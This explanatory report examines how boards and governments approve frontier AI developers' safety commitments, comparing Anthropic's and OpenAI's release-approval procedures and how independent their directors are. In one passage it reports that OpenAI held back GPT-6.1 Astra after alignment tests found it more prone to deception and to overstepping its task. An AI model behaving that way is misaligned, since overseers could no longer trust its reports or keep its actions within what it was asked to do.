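# Board and government ratification of frontier AI developers' safety commitments

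## What it means to ratify a safety commitment

A safety commitment is a public promise by a company that builds advanced AI models about how it will test, secure, release or withhold those models. To ratify a commitment is to approve it formally, and the approval must come from a body other than the person who announced it. In practice, that body is the company's board of directors or a government. Many documents on the subject use "approve", "sign" or "endorse" instead, and "ratification" covers them all.

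On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed a short voluntary text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("the Accord"). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They signed for their firms as well as themselves, since the text says "each of our companies are committed to doing this" (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026). Among other things, they promised that an independent committee of each company's board would oversee model safety. On 3 December the White House gave the first dates for carrying this out. The companies "will aim to" have such a committee meet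 by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026).

Six executives had therefore promised something that only their boards could deliver. Mascellino's account of the signing mentions no vote by any board.

### The company and its parts

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model near the limit of what current systems can do. Its developer often has a safety framework, a written policy on severe risks that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are two examples. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and note that most such risk management is still voluntary.

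The usual reference for company-law terms is Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board of directors manages the corporation's business or directs the people who do. The board acts as a body. Unless the company's rules say otherwise, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. To act without a meeting, every director must consent in writing. Officers, such as a chief executive or a president, hold posts whose duties are set by the bylaws or a board resolution. A chief executive who also sits on the board ordinarily has one vote there. The board can give a defined task to a committee of one or more directors, which can exercise most of the board's powers within that task but cannot amend the bylaws.

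Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines these as for-profit companies whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. Directors do not owe this duty to any member of the public, and they satisfy it by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgment would approve of that decision. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling that these directors need not pursue the highest price for stockholders to the exclusion of the public benefit. Directors may therefore put safety ahead of money, but their company's status does not commit them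 to any particular safeguard.

### Ratification in company law and in treaty law

In company law, to ratify an act is to adopt it after somebody else has done it in one's name. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes the standard American definition, "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". Under this definition, the ratified act counts as if an agent with actual authority had done it.

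An old oil company case shows the mechanism. The president of Italo Petroleum had signed promissory notes, one of them for $35,222.25 in place of a dividend, and the company later denied that he had the authority. Rodney (1945), in *Hannigan v. Italo Petroleum Corp. of America*, wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court that if the directors had approved the notes with knowledge of the facts, the notes bound the company. A board can ratify whatever it could have authorised in the first place. It can do so expressly or by implication, for instance by keeping the proceeds, and the approval takes effect from the date of the original act. (The court did not find that Italo's board had ratified anything. It sent the case back so that the plaintiff could try to prove it.)

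Ratification requires informed and specific consent. DeMott, in *Ratification*, says that the approving party must know all the material facts and identify the conduct it is approving, so open-ended assent does not count. In her example, a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client recovered the same sum from a state bar fund, and the insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by taking it. A Colorado court would not accept this without further facts, because the paperwork did not state that taking the payment would approve the deal. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a model jury instruction from a federal appeals court, likewise requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge. By that standard, a board that resolves to "support the company's safety work" without having read the pledge has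 ratified very little of it.

Treaty law also has two steps. An envoy signs the text, and the state then confirms through its constitutional procedure that it consents to be bound. If a treaty requires ratification, signature alone does not make the state a party, but the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) obliges a signatory not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime.

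The company-law comparison fits the relation between a chief executive and a board fairly well. DeMott compares being able to ratify later to holding an option, because the holder can wait to see whether the deal still looks attractive before deciding. A board that has not voted on a safety pledge has the same advantage over a public that has already heard the promise.

Ratifying a safety commitment achieves less than ratifying a promissory note, whose holder can sue on it. The Accord carries no penalties and no agency supervises it, as Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. Treating the signature as fully authorised from the start therefore helps little, because even an authorised signature would not be binding. Approval also cannot replace work that was never done, so a vote in January would not make up for an audit that nobody performed in October.

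Delaware's judges are cautious about applying agency rules in company law. Potter Anderson's *Espinoza v. Zuckerberg* (2015) summarises a ruling that Mark Zuckerberg's approval did not ratify a decision in which the board had a conflict of interest. The court reasoned that an ordinary principal who ratifies a decision bears the consequences alone, whereas a majority stockholder's conduct also affects others. Safety commitments are even further from the ordinary case, because most of the people a dangerous model would put at risk own no shares in its developer.

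The words "accord" and "signatory" suggest a comparison with treaties, which is accurate in that signing and confirming are separate steps, but not in the government's role. A state that ratifies a treaty binds itself to what its own envoy signed. The six executives were not Trump's envoys, and his signature could not replace their boards' consent. His act is better called an endorsement, meaning public support for a commitment without a legal duty or a penalty.

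Lawyers also use "ratify" in narrower ways. Morris James' *Supreme Court Clarifies Stockholder Ratification Law* explains that a vote by Delaware stockholders counts as ratification only if the directors could have acted without it. A vote that the law requires is called approval. Faegre Drinker's *Ratification of Defective Corporate Acts* (2024) describes a statutory procedure that companies can use to repair acts that are void or voidable for lack of proper authorisation. A voluntary pledge doesn't need this procedure if the executive who signed it had the power to do so.

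### Six states of a commitment

Much confusion about AI commitments comes from treating one of the following states as evidence of another.

| State | What has happened | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Someone speaking for the company has made the promise in public | A text precise enough to check |
| Signed by an executive | An officer has put a name to a written text | The board's assent |
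| Approved by the board | The directors, or a committee with the power to do so, have voted for it | Staff, money and action |
| Carried out | The company has done what it promised | Confirmation from outside |
| Checked by an outsider | A person or body outside the company has examined whether it did so | Publication of the findings, or any consequence |
| Legally enforceable | A court or regulator can order compliance or penalise its absence | Compliance |

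Commitments can skip stages or go through them out of order. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a group of developers agreed to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had already met that part of the commitment by publishing theirs in 2023. Others did not publish theirs for some time after agreeing. Seven signatories, including Nvidia and Mistral AI, still had no published framework around early 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index by the research organisation METR, which evaluates frontier models.

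Outside testing can also be arranged before developers promise external audits. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced arrangements for a government institute to test and evaluate models with Anthropic and OpenAI, two years before the Accord's signers promised external auditors. But testing a model is different from checking whether its developer kept a promise. An evaluator can establish that a model is good at breaking into computers without examining whether its developer met its security commitments.

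Legal force is also independent of the rest. A board can vote unanimously for a policy that no court would enforce, and a legislature can impose a duty on a company whose board never discussed it. Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary practices into legal requirements.

The Accord's status after 3 December is easy to misread. The White House described a committee meeting to review compliance with the Accord, which is oversight. A vote by the full board to adopt the Accord would be a separate act, and the directors of a Delaware company would not need until January for it because they could all consent in writing within a day.

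### A pledge signed on Monday

Suppose the chief executive of a Delaware public benefit corporation signs a safety pledge before the board has voted on it. Under the pledge, the company will set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee receive the auditor's reports.

By Tuesday the company has most likely made a statement in its own name. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) bases actual authority on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has conveyed. A chief executive whose job includes speaking for the company on policy could probably believe that the company wants a general statement of intent. Managers can therefore start recruiting the team and looking for an auditor, but they cannot truthfully tell anyone that the board has approved. The chief executive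 also cannot create the committee, because the Delaware Code gives that power to the board.

The directors can adopt the pledge, ask for a narrower one or refuse it. They owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, according to *The Delaware Way*, a state guide to the subject, and courts defer to the business judgment of directors who fulfil them. A public benefit corporation's balancing duty would probably allow any of the three choices if the directors informed themselves and had no conflict of interest. They may rely in good faith on reports from officers and carefully chosen experts, so a director need not test the model if the chief executive reports that the new controls work.

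A board that does not want to ratify a pledge is safer refusing it than doing nothing. According to DeMott, silence alone is not consent, but a court may infer consent from past dealings or from a benefit that the principal knowingly keeps. If the company advertised the pledge to customers for months with the board's knowledge, someone could argue that the board had adopted it by conduct. That argument looks weak for a pledge with no counterparty, since the company could not return goodwill as it could the proceeds of a loan.

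The public has the least to rely on. People outside the company know that a named officer signed a particular text on a particular day, and they can cite that text to argue that the company should comply. They have no good reason yet to assume that the committee will exist or that the directors have read the pledge. They also cannot sue to enforce the balancing duty, because the Delaware Code lets only stockholders with a minimum holding bring such suits.

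When a board approves the text of a safety pledge, the pledge becomes company policy. The board can then appoint any committee it calls for, and an officer who ignores the policy is defying the directors as well as breaking a public promise. But approval changes little about the public's legal position, and the same directors could repeal the policy a week later.

### Delay, partial performance, revision and reversal

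A company delays when it misses the date it gave for doing something but still stands by the promise to do it. A promise without a date cannot be late in this sense, so the Accord's board committees could not have been overdue before the White House announced a date for them. Whether a company is late can also depend on how it worded the commitment. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report of "official deadlines", but if a company said it aimed to convene a committee by 31 January, it has arguably done what it said even if it tried and failed.

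Partial performance means that a company does only some of what it promised, or does all of it in a reduced form. The voluntary commitments that the Biden White House published in July 2023 are an example. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* (2024) describes a review by *MIT Technology Review* a year later, which found that companies had made progress on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and on watermarking AI-generated content, but had more to do on publicly reporting what their systems could do.

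Revision means that a company openly replaces the text of a commitment with a new one, which may be stricter or looser. A developer that amends its framework before releasing a model under the new terms has revised its commitment, but one that releases the model in violation of the old terms has broken it, even if it amends those terms afterwards.

A company reverses a promise when it withdraws it without replacing it with an equivalent, or acts directly against it. A revision that deletes a safeguard reverses that safeguard, even if the rest of the document grows longer. Silence is harder to classify. After the 2024 presidential election, FedScoop asked 16 companies whether they would keep their pledges to the Biden administration, and only some explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Declining to comment is not a withdrawal, but outsiders could not tell whether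 the two companies still regarded the pledges as in force.

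## How company boards approve safety policies and model releases

A company's board may have to decide whether to adopt a safety pledge, accept an assessment of how dangerous the company's models are, or release a particular model. Different people can have the power to make each decision, so directors who approved a safety framework may never vote on the risk assessments that executives make under it. An assessment also may not cover models that the company releases later.

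Anthropic and OpenAI both publish procedures for approving safety policies and model releases. At both companies, executives make most decisions about individual models. Some of Anthropic's decisions need board approval first, whereas OpenAI's board committee oversees decisions that executives can make on their own authority.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Four parties share decisions under this voluntary framework: the chief executive; the board; the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy; and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect a majority of its directors.

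| Decision | Who prepares it | Who decides | Who advises or hears of it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | The Trust advises | Anthropic publishes the new version by the day it takes effect |
| Accept a Risk Report | Anthropic's subject experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust must also approve if a marginal risk argument plays a major role | In other cases the board and the Trust hear of it after the decision | Every three to six months |
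| Release a model | Not specified | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The Trust receives regular briefings | At any time |

Anthropic's board has had to approve changes to the policy often. The company's public log lists five versions that took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). If the company followed its own procedure, the directors approved all five after consulting trustees, who could advise against a change but not block it.

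These approvals differed greatly in importance, so saying that Anthropic's board approved the policy means little without a version number. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite that dropped this commitment. Version 3.1 mostly clarified wording. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic show fully unredacted Risk Reports to as few as 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

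In October 2024, Anthropic also dropped the idea of having its board approve safety tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for this to be practical. Directors who meet a few times a year are better able to approve a rule that will stand for months than a test that researchers may replace within weeks. But the change also left them further from the evidence the company uses to decide on releases.

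### The Risk Report procedure

In a Risk Report, Anthropic sets out the risks of its models and its reasons for going ahead despite them. Each report covers every model that the public can use. It also covers models that only Anthropic's staff use if they pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports covered, either from automated research or from misalignment (a model pursuing goals that its developer did not intend). The report describes the situation on a "coverage date" at most 30 days before publication.

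Anthropic's experts first assess the risks and draft a report. For each threat, they must estimate the absolute risk, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy based on it. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

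Under the ordinary procedure, the directors receive the report after the decision. They can still object or overrule the officers, but the policy does not require Anthropic to wait for their response. Sending them the internal feedback is useful because a director who sees only the finished report would not know which parts Anthropic's staff had disputed.

Anthropic's procedure changes if the company relies on a marginal risk argument, the claim that a model adds little risk beyond what other developers' models already pose. If Anthropic judges that the absolute risk from AI systems across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with other developers, its report must also describe the competitors' models and safeguards, how much the comparison mattered, the benefits of continuing, and what Anthropic did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.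 If the comparison plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must also both explicitly approve the report.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that if developers measure themselves against each other, one company's lower standard lowers the baseline for the rest. It also cites the opposing view of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage while others proceed with weaker safeguards. Both points can be true, and a chief executive trying to keep up with competitors is poorly placed to weigh them alone, which is a good reason to ask for approvals beyond the chief executive's.

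The phrase "a major role" is the weak point because Anthropic does not define it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include making judgment calls on how to interpret the policy. The officer may therefore be the one who decides whether their own decision needs further approval.

### The Trust's powers over external review

On 29 April 2026, in version 3.2, Anthropic gave the Trust two powers over external review and promised it regular briefings. The Trust can request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. Anthropic only consults the board on that selection. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company.

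Without a request from the Trust, Anthropic must commission a full review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted. A highly capable model is, roughly, one that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that is part of a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by automated research. This threshold is high, so the Trust's right to request a review matters most for models below it.

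Reviewers see the report with almost no redactions. They comment on its reasoning, evidence and redactions, and can publish their disagreements as long as they leave out confidential details. A review that the Trust requests can be private. Reviewers cannot stop a release, only give trustees, directors and the public better grounds for objecting to one.

### One Risk Report, with and without a marginal risk argument

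Suppose Anthropic prepares a Risk Report with a coverage date of 1 March. The report covers a new model that could give a competent team of biologists real help with dangerous work if they got past its safeguards.

In the first hypothetical scenario, the safeguards hold up well in testing. The experts conclude that the remaining risk is low in absolute terms and that the model's benefits justify it. A few colleagues complain that the testers gave up too early, so the team runs more tests and adds the results to the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report on 15 March and send it to the board and the Trust. Anthropic publishes it by 31 March. The company has fully complied with its policy, even though no director or trustee has voted on the report.

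In the second version, the testers find a reliable way around the safeguards, and the experts can no longer call the absolute risk low. They argue instead that two competitors already sell equally capable models with weaker protections, so withholding this one would do little for public safety. Anthropic must add its analysis of the competitors and the other material that such a comparison requires. The same two executives can still approve the report if the comparison is only a supporting point, but they need the board and the Trust if the case for proceeding depends on it.

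Suppose next that the board approves the report on 22 March and the Trust refuses. Anthropic would then lack an approval that its policy requires, so it could not proceed on the basis of this argument without breaking the policy. It could improve the safeguards until it no longer needed the argument. But Risk Reports cover models that are already on sale, and the policy does not specify what should happen to such a model after a refusal.

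Executives could also rewrite the report so that it relied less on the competitors, without changing the model. Others in the company might notice, because at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least one director must be among the people who can receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also gives the board quarterly updates on such complaints, including those it could not substantiate.

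An outside review might come too late to inform the vote. For example, if the Trust requests one and the executives submit the report to the board and the Trust on 15 March, Anthropic has until 22 March to share it with the reviewers and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, by 21 April. The directors and trustees may have voted weeks earlier. Anthropic plans to work towards finishing such reviews before the two bodies consider the report, but does not yet require this. The trustees could wait for the comments, since the policy sets no deadline for their approval, but a long wait would force Anthropic to choose a later coverage date and update the report.

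### Releases between Risk Reports

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every new model. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, it publishes a shorter analysis of that model. The rule about board and Trust approval mentions the Risk Report but not these shorter analyses.

It is not entirely clear when the board and the Trust must approve a marginal risk argument that Anthropic relies on to release a model between two Risk Reports. On a strict reading, the company cannot "move forward" until they have approved a Risk Report that contains the argument. On a looser reading, executives can release the model and put the argument in the next report, up to six months later. The strict reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because approval after the release does not protect anyone in the meantime.

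Anthropic's board has no routine vote on stopping a release either. The company has promised to delay its most capable models in certain situations, for instance if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It names no separate approver who must judge whether such a situation has arisen. Version 3.1 of its safety policy makes explicit that the company may also pause for other reasons.

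### Who decides at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the approval process starts with the Safety Advisory Group, which is an internal group of company leaders from different departments, not a board committee. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

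OpenAI staff write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on how they would contain its risks. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation and is responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept remaining risks. Stelling and colleagues note that it can also decide without the group's participation.

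The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, comes after the leadership in the approval process. Its powers have grown since the board created it in May 2024. Its initial role was to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions (OpenAI, 2024). It reviewed the company's practices for 90 days. After the full board considered its recommendations, OpenAI adopted them in five areas, one of which was to bring its safety frameworks together. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* also reports that the committee reviewed the criteria for launching the o1 model and the results of the model's safety evaluations.

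By February 2025 the committee's work included overseeing major model releases, according to OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). The Preparedness Framework allows it to see how the process works, review decisions and require reports from the leadership. "Where necessary, the Board may reverse a decision" or order a different course of action. The terms OpenAI accepted from the attorneys general of California and Delaware also concern the committee's powers.

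The power to reverse a decision can be as strong as a requirement to approve it if the people who hold that power are paying attention, but the two have different results when nobody acts. Anthropic has to wait if its directors fail to vote on a report that rests mainly on a marginal risk argument, because the report needs their approval, while an OpenAI release goes ahead if the company's committee does nothing.

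In a November 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that determinations "may be reviewed". This wording permits a review but does not require one, so outsiders cannot infer from the committee's existence that it reviewed any given model before release.

The imagined Risk Report would go through a simpler process at OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group would examine the dangerous biology model and its safeguards and make a recommendation, and the leadership would then decide. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI, like Anthropic, allows itself to consider competitors' practices when judging whether its safeguards are adequate. But under the general rule in OpenAI's framework, the leadership decides in both versions of the scenario, and the committee oversees the decision. The directors would become more involved if they chose to or if somebody alerted them.

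OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet Californian and European requirements. When announcing it, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The two overlap, so a claim that the board or its committee "approved OpenAI's safety framework" is ambiguous unless it names the framework.

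### The decisions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decisions about two models in the autumn of 2026 tested this procedure. GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company placed at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. An earlier assessment had concluded only that Astra might reach this level. OpenAI then gathered more evidence, made the designation and prepared stronger safeguards for the release.

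It is harder to establish who made the final decision to release Astra, and whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed it first. Under the written procedure, the decision would have gone from the Safety Advisory Group to the leadership, with the committee overseeing both. But the procedure is weak evidence of what happened with Astra, especially because it makes the committee's review optional. For o1, OpenAI reported that the committee had examined the launch criteria and the test results. A similar statement about Astra would have to cover the Critical designation, the adequacy of the new safeguards and the release itself, because the committee could have reviewed any one without the others.

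OpenAI made the opposite decision about its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and in late September abandoned the release planned for October. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models, and was more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. The headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) includes the quote that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

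Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. CBS News attributes the choice to OpenAI as a company, so the leadership may have followed a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group or acted on its own, or the committee may have intervened. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that a private company made it without outside authority. He gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects that it should not have been the company's to make. His description does not identify who inside OpenAI made the final decision.

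OpenAI's leadership may not have needed the directors to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Executives ordinarily have the authority to decline to release a product, and OpenAI's framework lets the leadership reject a model without asking the committee. The committee's powers matter more when the leadership wants to release a model that the directors would rather stop. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI was willing to give up a planned release, but it is poor evidence of how the board would act in a dispute with management.

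### How twelve companies' frameworks compare

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, published the broadest comparison of such procedures in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. They scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published after promising to do so at the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

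A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, 25% if it covers it partially, and 90% if it covers it in comprehensive detail. One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

One governance criterion concerns oversight by a risk committee of the board. Only three companies scored above 10% on it.

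| Company | Overall score | Governance | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 90% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% or less |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% or less |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 10% or less |
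| Magic | 11% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 90% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 10% or less |

OpenAI scored 90% on this criterion for its Safety and Security Committee. Naver, a South Korean internet company, earned the same score because its board or risk management committee makes the final decisions, but its overall score was only 10%. A company can let directors make final decisions while telling them very little about how it would recognise a dangerous model. Anthropic scored 25% on this criterion because it had no designated risk committee, although its board approved the policy and received reports. It still led on governance as a whole.

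The names of these bodies can be misleading. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, has a "Frontier AI Governance Board" made up of four of its managers, including its general counsel. The assessors counted it as a management committee and gave it 90% under a different criterion.

The scores measure published promises, so a company would do well with a detailed framework even if it ignored it, and badly with a short one even if its directors were careful. In one example from the paper, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The ranking also depends on the method. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also helped write the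 framework of G42, which came third. The paper discloses this, but it is still a reason to be a little wary of that score.

A company that combined the best governance provisions from all twelve companies would score 75% for governance, compared with a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that boards could borrow much of what is missing from banking, nuclear power and aviation, which have long used risk committees and internal audits. If so, the low governance scores are due less to a lack of knowledge than to companies' decisions not to adopt what others already do.

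Several scores are now out of date, most clearly Anthropic's, which were based on version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The 25% for its board does not reflect the later rule that directors must approve some Risk Reports, though the policy still assigns this task to the whole board rather than a committee. The 75% for having an oversight body outside the board predates the Trust's powers over external review. Two other scores now look too high. Anthropic received 100% for specifying how often it would evaluate its models, in terms of both time and computing power, but the February 2026 rewrite of the policy replaced that arrangement. It also received 50% for its policy on halting development, largely because of a unilateral promise to pause, which the rewrite removed.

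Anthropic's 75% score for external audit probably still holds, because the company still commissions a third-party review about once a year, and the review still covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its safeguards worked. OpenAI's 35% score for governance may be out of date, because its May 2026 framework has dedicated sections on accepting risks and allocating responsibility. The other scores are best read as describing late 2025.

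### Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia

Stelling and colleagues found that none of these four companies' frameworks gave a committee of directors a defined part in approving risk assessments or releases. A board can also assign this work in a committee's charter, which the assessors would not have counted, so a company with a low score may still have given its directors a role that its framework did not describe.

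Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific about who takes part in decisions. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that could do so, including an AGI Safety Council. Version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". It also refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to the framework, but doesn't identify them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include Alphabet's board. Version 3.0 also allows the company to justify deployment with a marginal risk argument. Anthropic requires its board and Trust to approve a decision that depends on this argument, but Google DeepMind's framework names no comparable approver.

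Meta explains more clearly how it decides whether to go ahead with a model or stop, and the assessors gave its protocol for this 75%. It promises to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes it describes, so the decision again depends partly on what other companies have released. The framework refers to a leadership team, and the assessors gave Meta partial credit for this as a management risk committee.

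xAI, now owned by SpaceX, has published a less detailed procedure. It scored 10% for its decision protocol and 0% for reporting risks to senior management or the board. It wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were material and unjustifiable. In August 2025 it revised its framework to use "may" in many places where a February draft had used "would". Nvidia promises regular safety drills and has teams with the authority to intervene in risk management, but it does not specify exactly what roles these teams have. It scored 0% for internal audit.

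To carry out the Accord, the boards of all four companies will have to create an independent committee on model safety or give the task to an existing one. To match even the formal terms of OpenAI's arrangement, they would also have to publish which decisions the committee can review and whether it can reverse them.

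## How independent the approving bodies are

A board committee can have the legal power to reverse any release and still not restrain the company in practice. The Accord's signers promised that their safety committees would be independent, which in ordinary corporate usage mainly means that the members do not work for the company. This is a weak standard, because a director from outside the company can still owe the seat to its chief executive.

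The argument that board approval restrains management has four premises:

1. Management does not choose the people who check it.
2. Those people get the relevant facts before a decision takes effect.
3. They can stop the action, and it stays stopped.
4. They will stop it even when that is expensive.

The argument needs all four premises. Independent directors who learn of a release from the news cannot prevent it, and well-informed ones will probably not try if the chief executive can replace them. In practice, each premise holds only to some degree. Anthropic and OpenAI have the most elaborate governance structures of the Accord's signers, and the two structures have different strengths.

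### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Even in a public benefit corporation, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Anthropic concluded that directors would therefore still favour stockholders' financial interests, so in 2023 it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust as "a different kind of stockholder" to balance this. The Trust has seats for five trustees and elects directors through a special class of stock, Class T.

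Anthropic's board picked the first trustees. Since then the sitting trustees have chosen their successors, who serve one-year terms. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped to design the Trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments. Management can therefore give its opinion on who should become a trustee but can't vote on the appointment.

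The documents for Anthropic's share offering, which it filed publicly on 26 October 2026, add a second centre of power. NDTV Profit describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | The class sold in the offering |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No economic rights |
| F | Founder LLC, an entity of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No economic rights |
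| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Generally becomes Class A if sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors; generally no other vote | No economic rights |

Class F is a single share. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven founders directs its vote, so any four of them can decide every general shareholder vote. The founders' voting power is far larger than their economic stake, which The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* puts at about 10%. Class A holders, including the founders through shares they own personally, together have the other 49.9% of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

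These terms come from the October filing and a later amendment. A final prospectus normally adds the price without changing such terms. Anthropic set the price at $83 a share, and trading began on 19 November. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion from the offering and $26 billion from a private placement. Press accounts describe the money as raised but do not give the closing date, when the underwriters pay for the shares.

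Anthropic now has a board safety and risk committee that helps oversee model safety and security. Stelling and colleagues had found this kind of committee missing from its 2025 framework. The committee's members include Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House, according to a Reuters report on the filing published by KSL.

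### Seven seats and four votes

*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report (Ortutay, 2026), describes how the seven directors on Anthropic's board are chosen. The Trust elects three on its own. Other shareholders elect another three, but the founders cast 50.1% of that vote, so they can in practice choose all three. The Trust nominates the seventh director but can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

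The Trust's majority is weaker than originally planned. According to Morley and colleagues, the Trust was eventually to elect three of five directors without needing anyone's consent. In the listed company, it fills three of seven seats by itself and shares control of a fourth.

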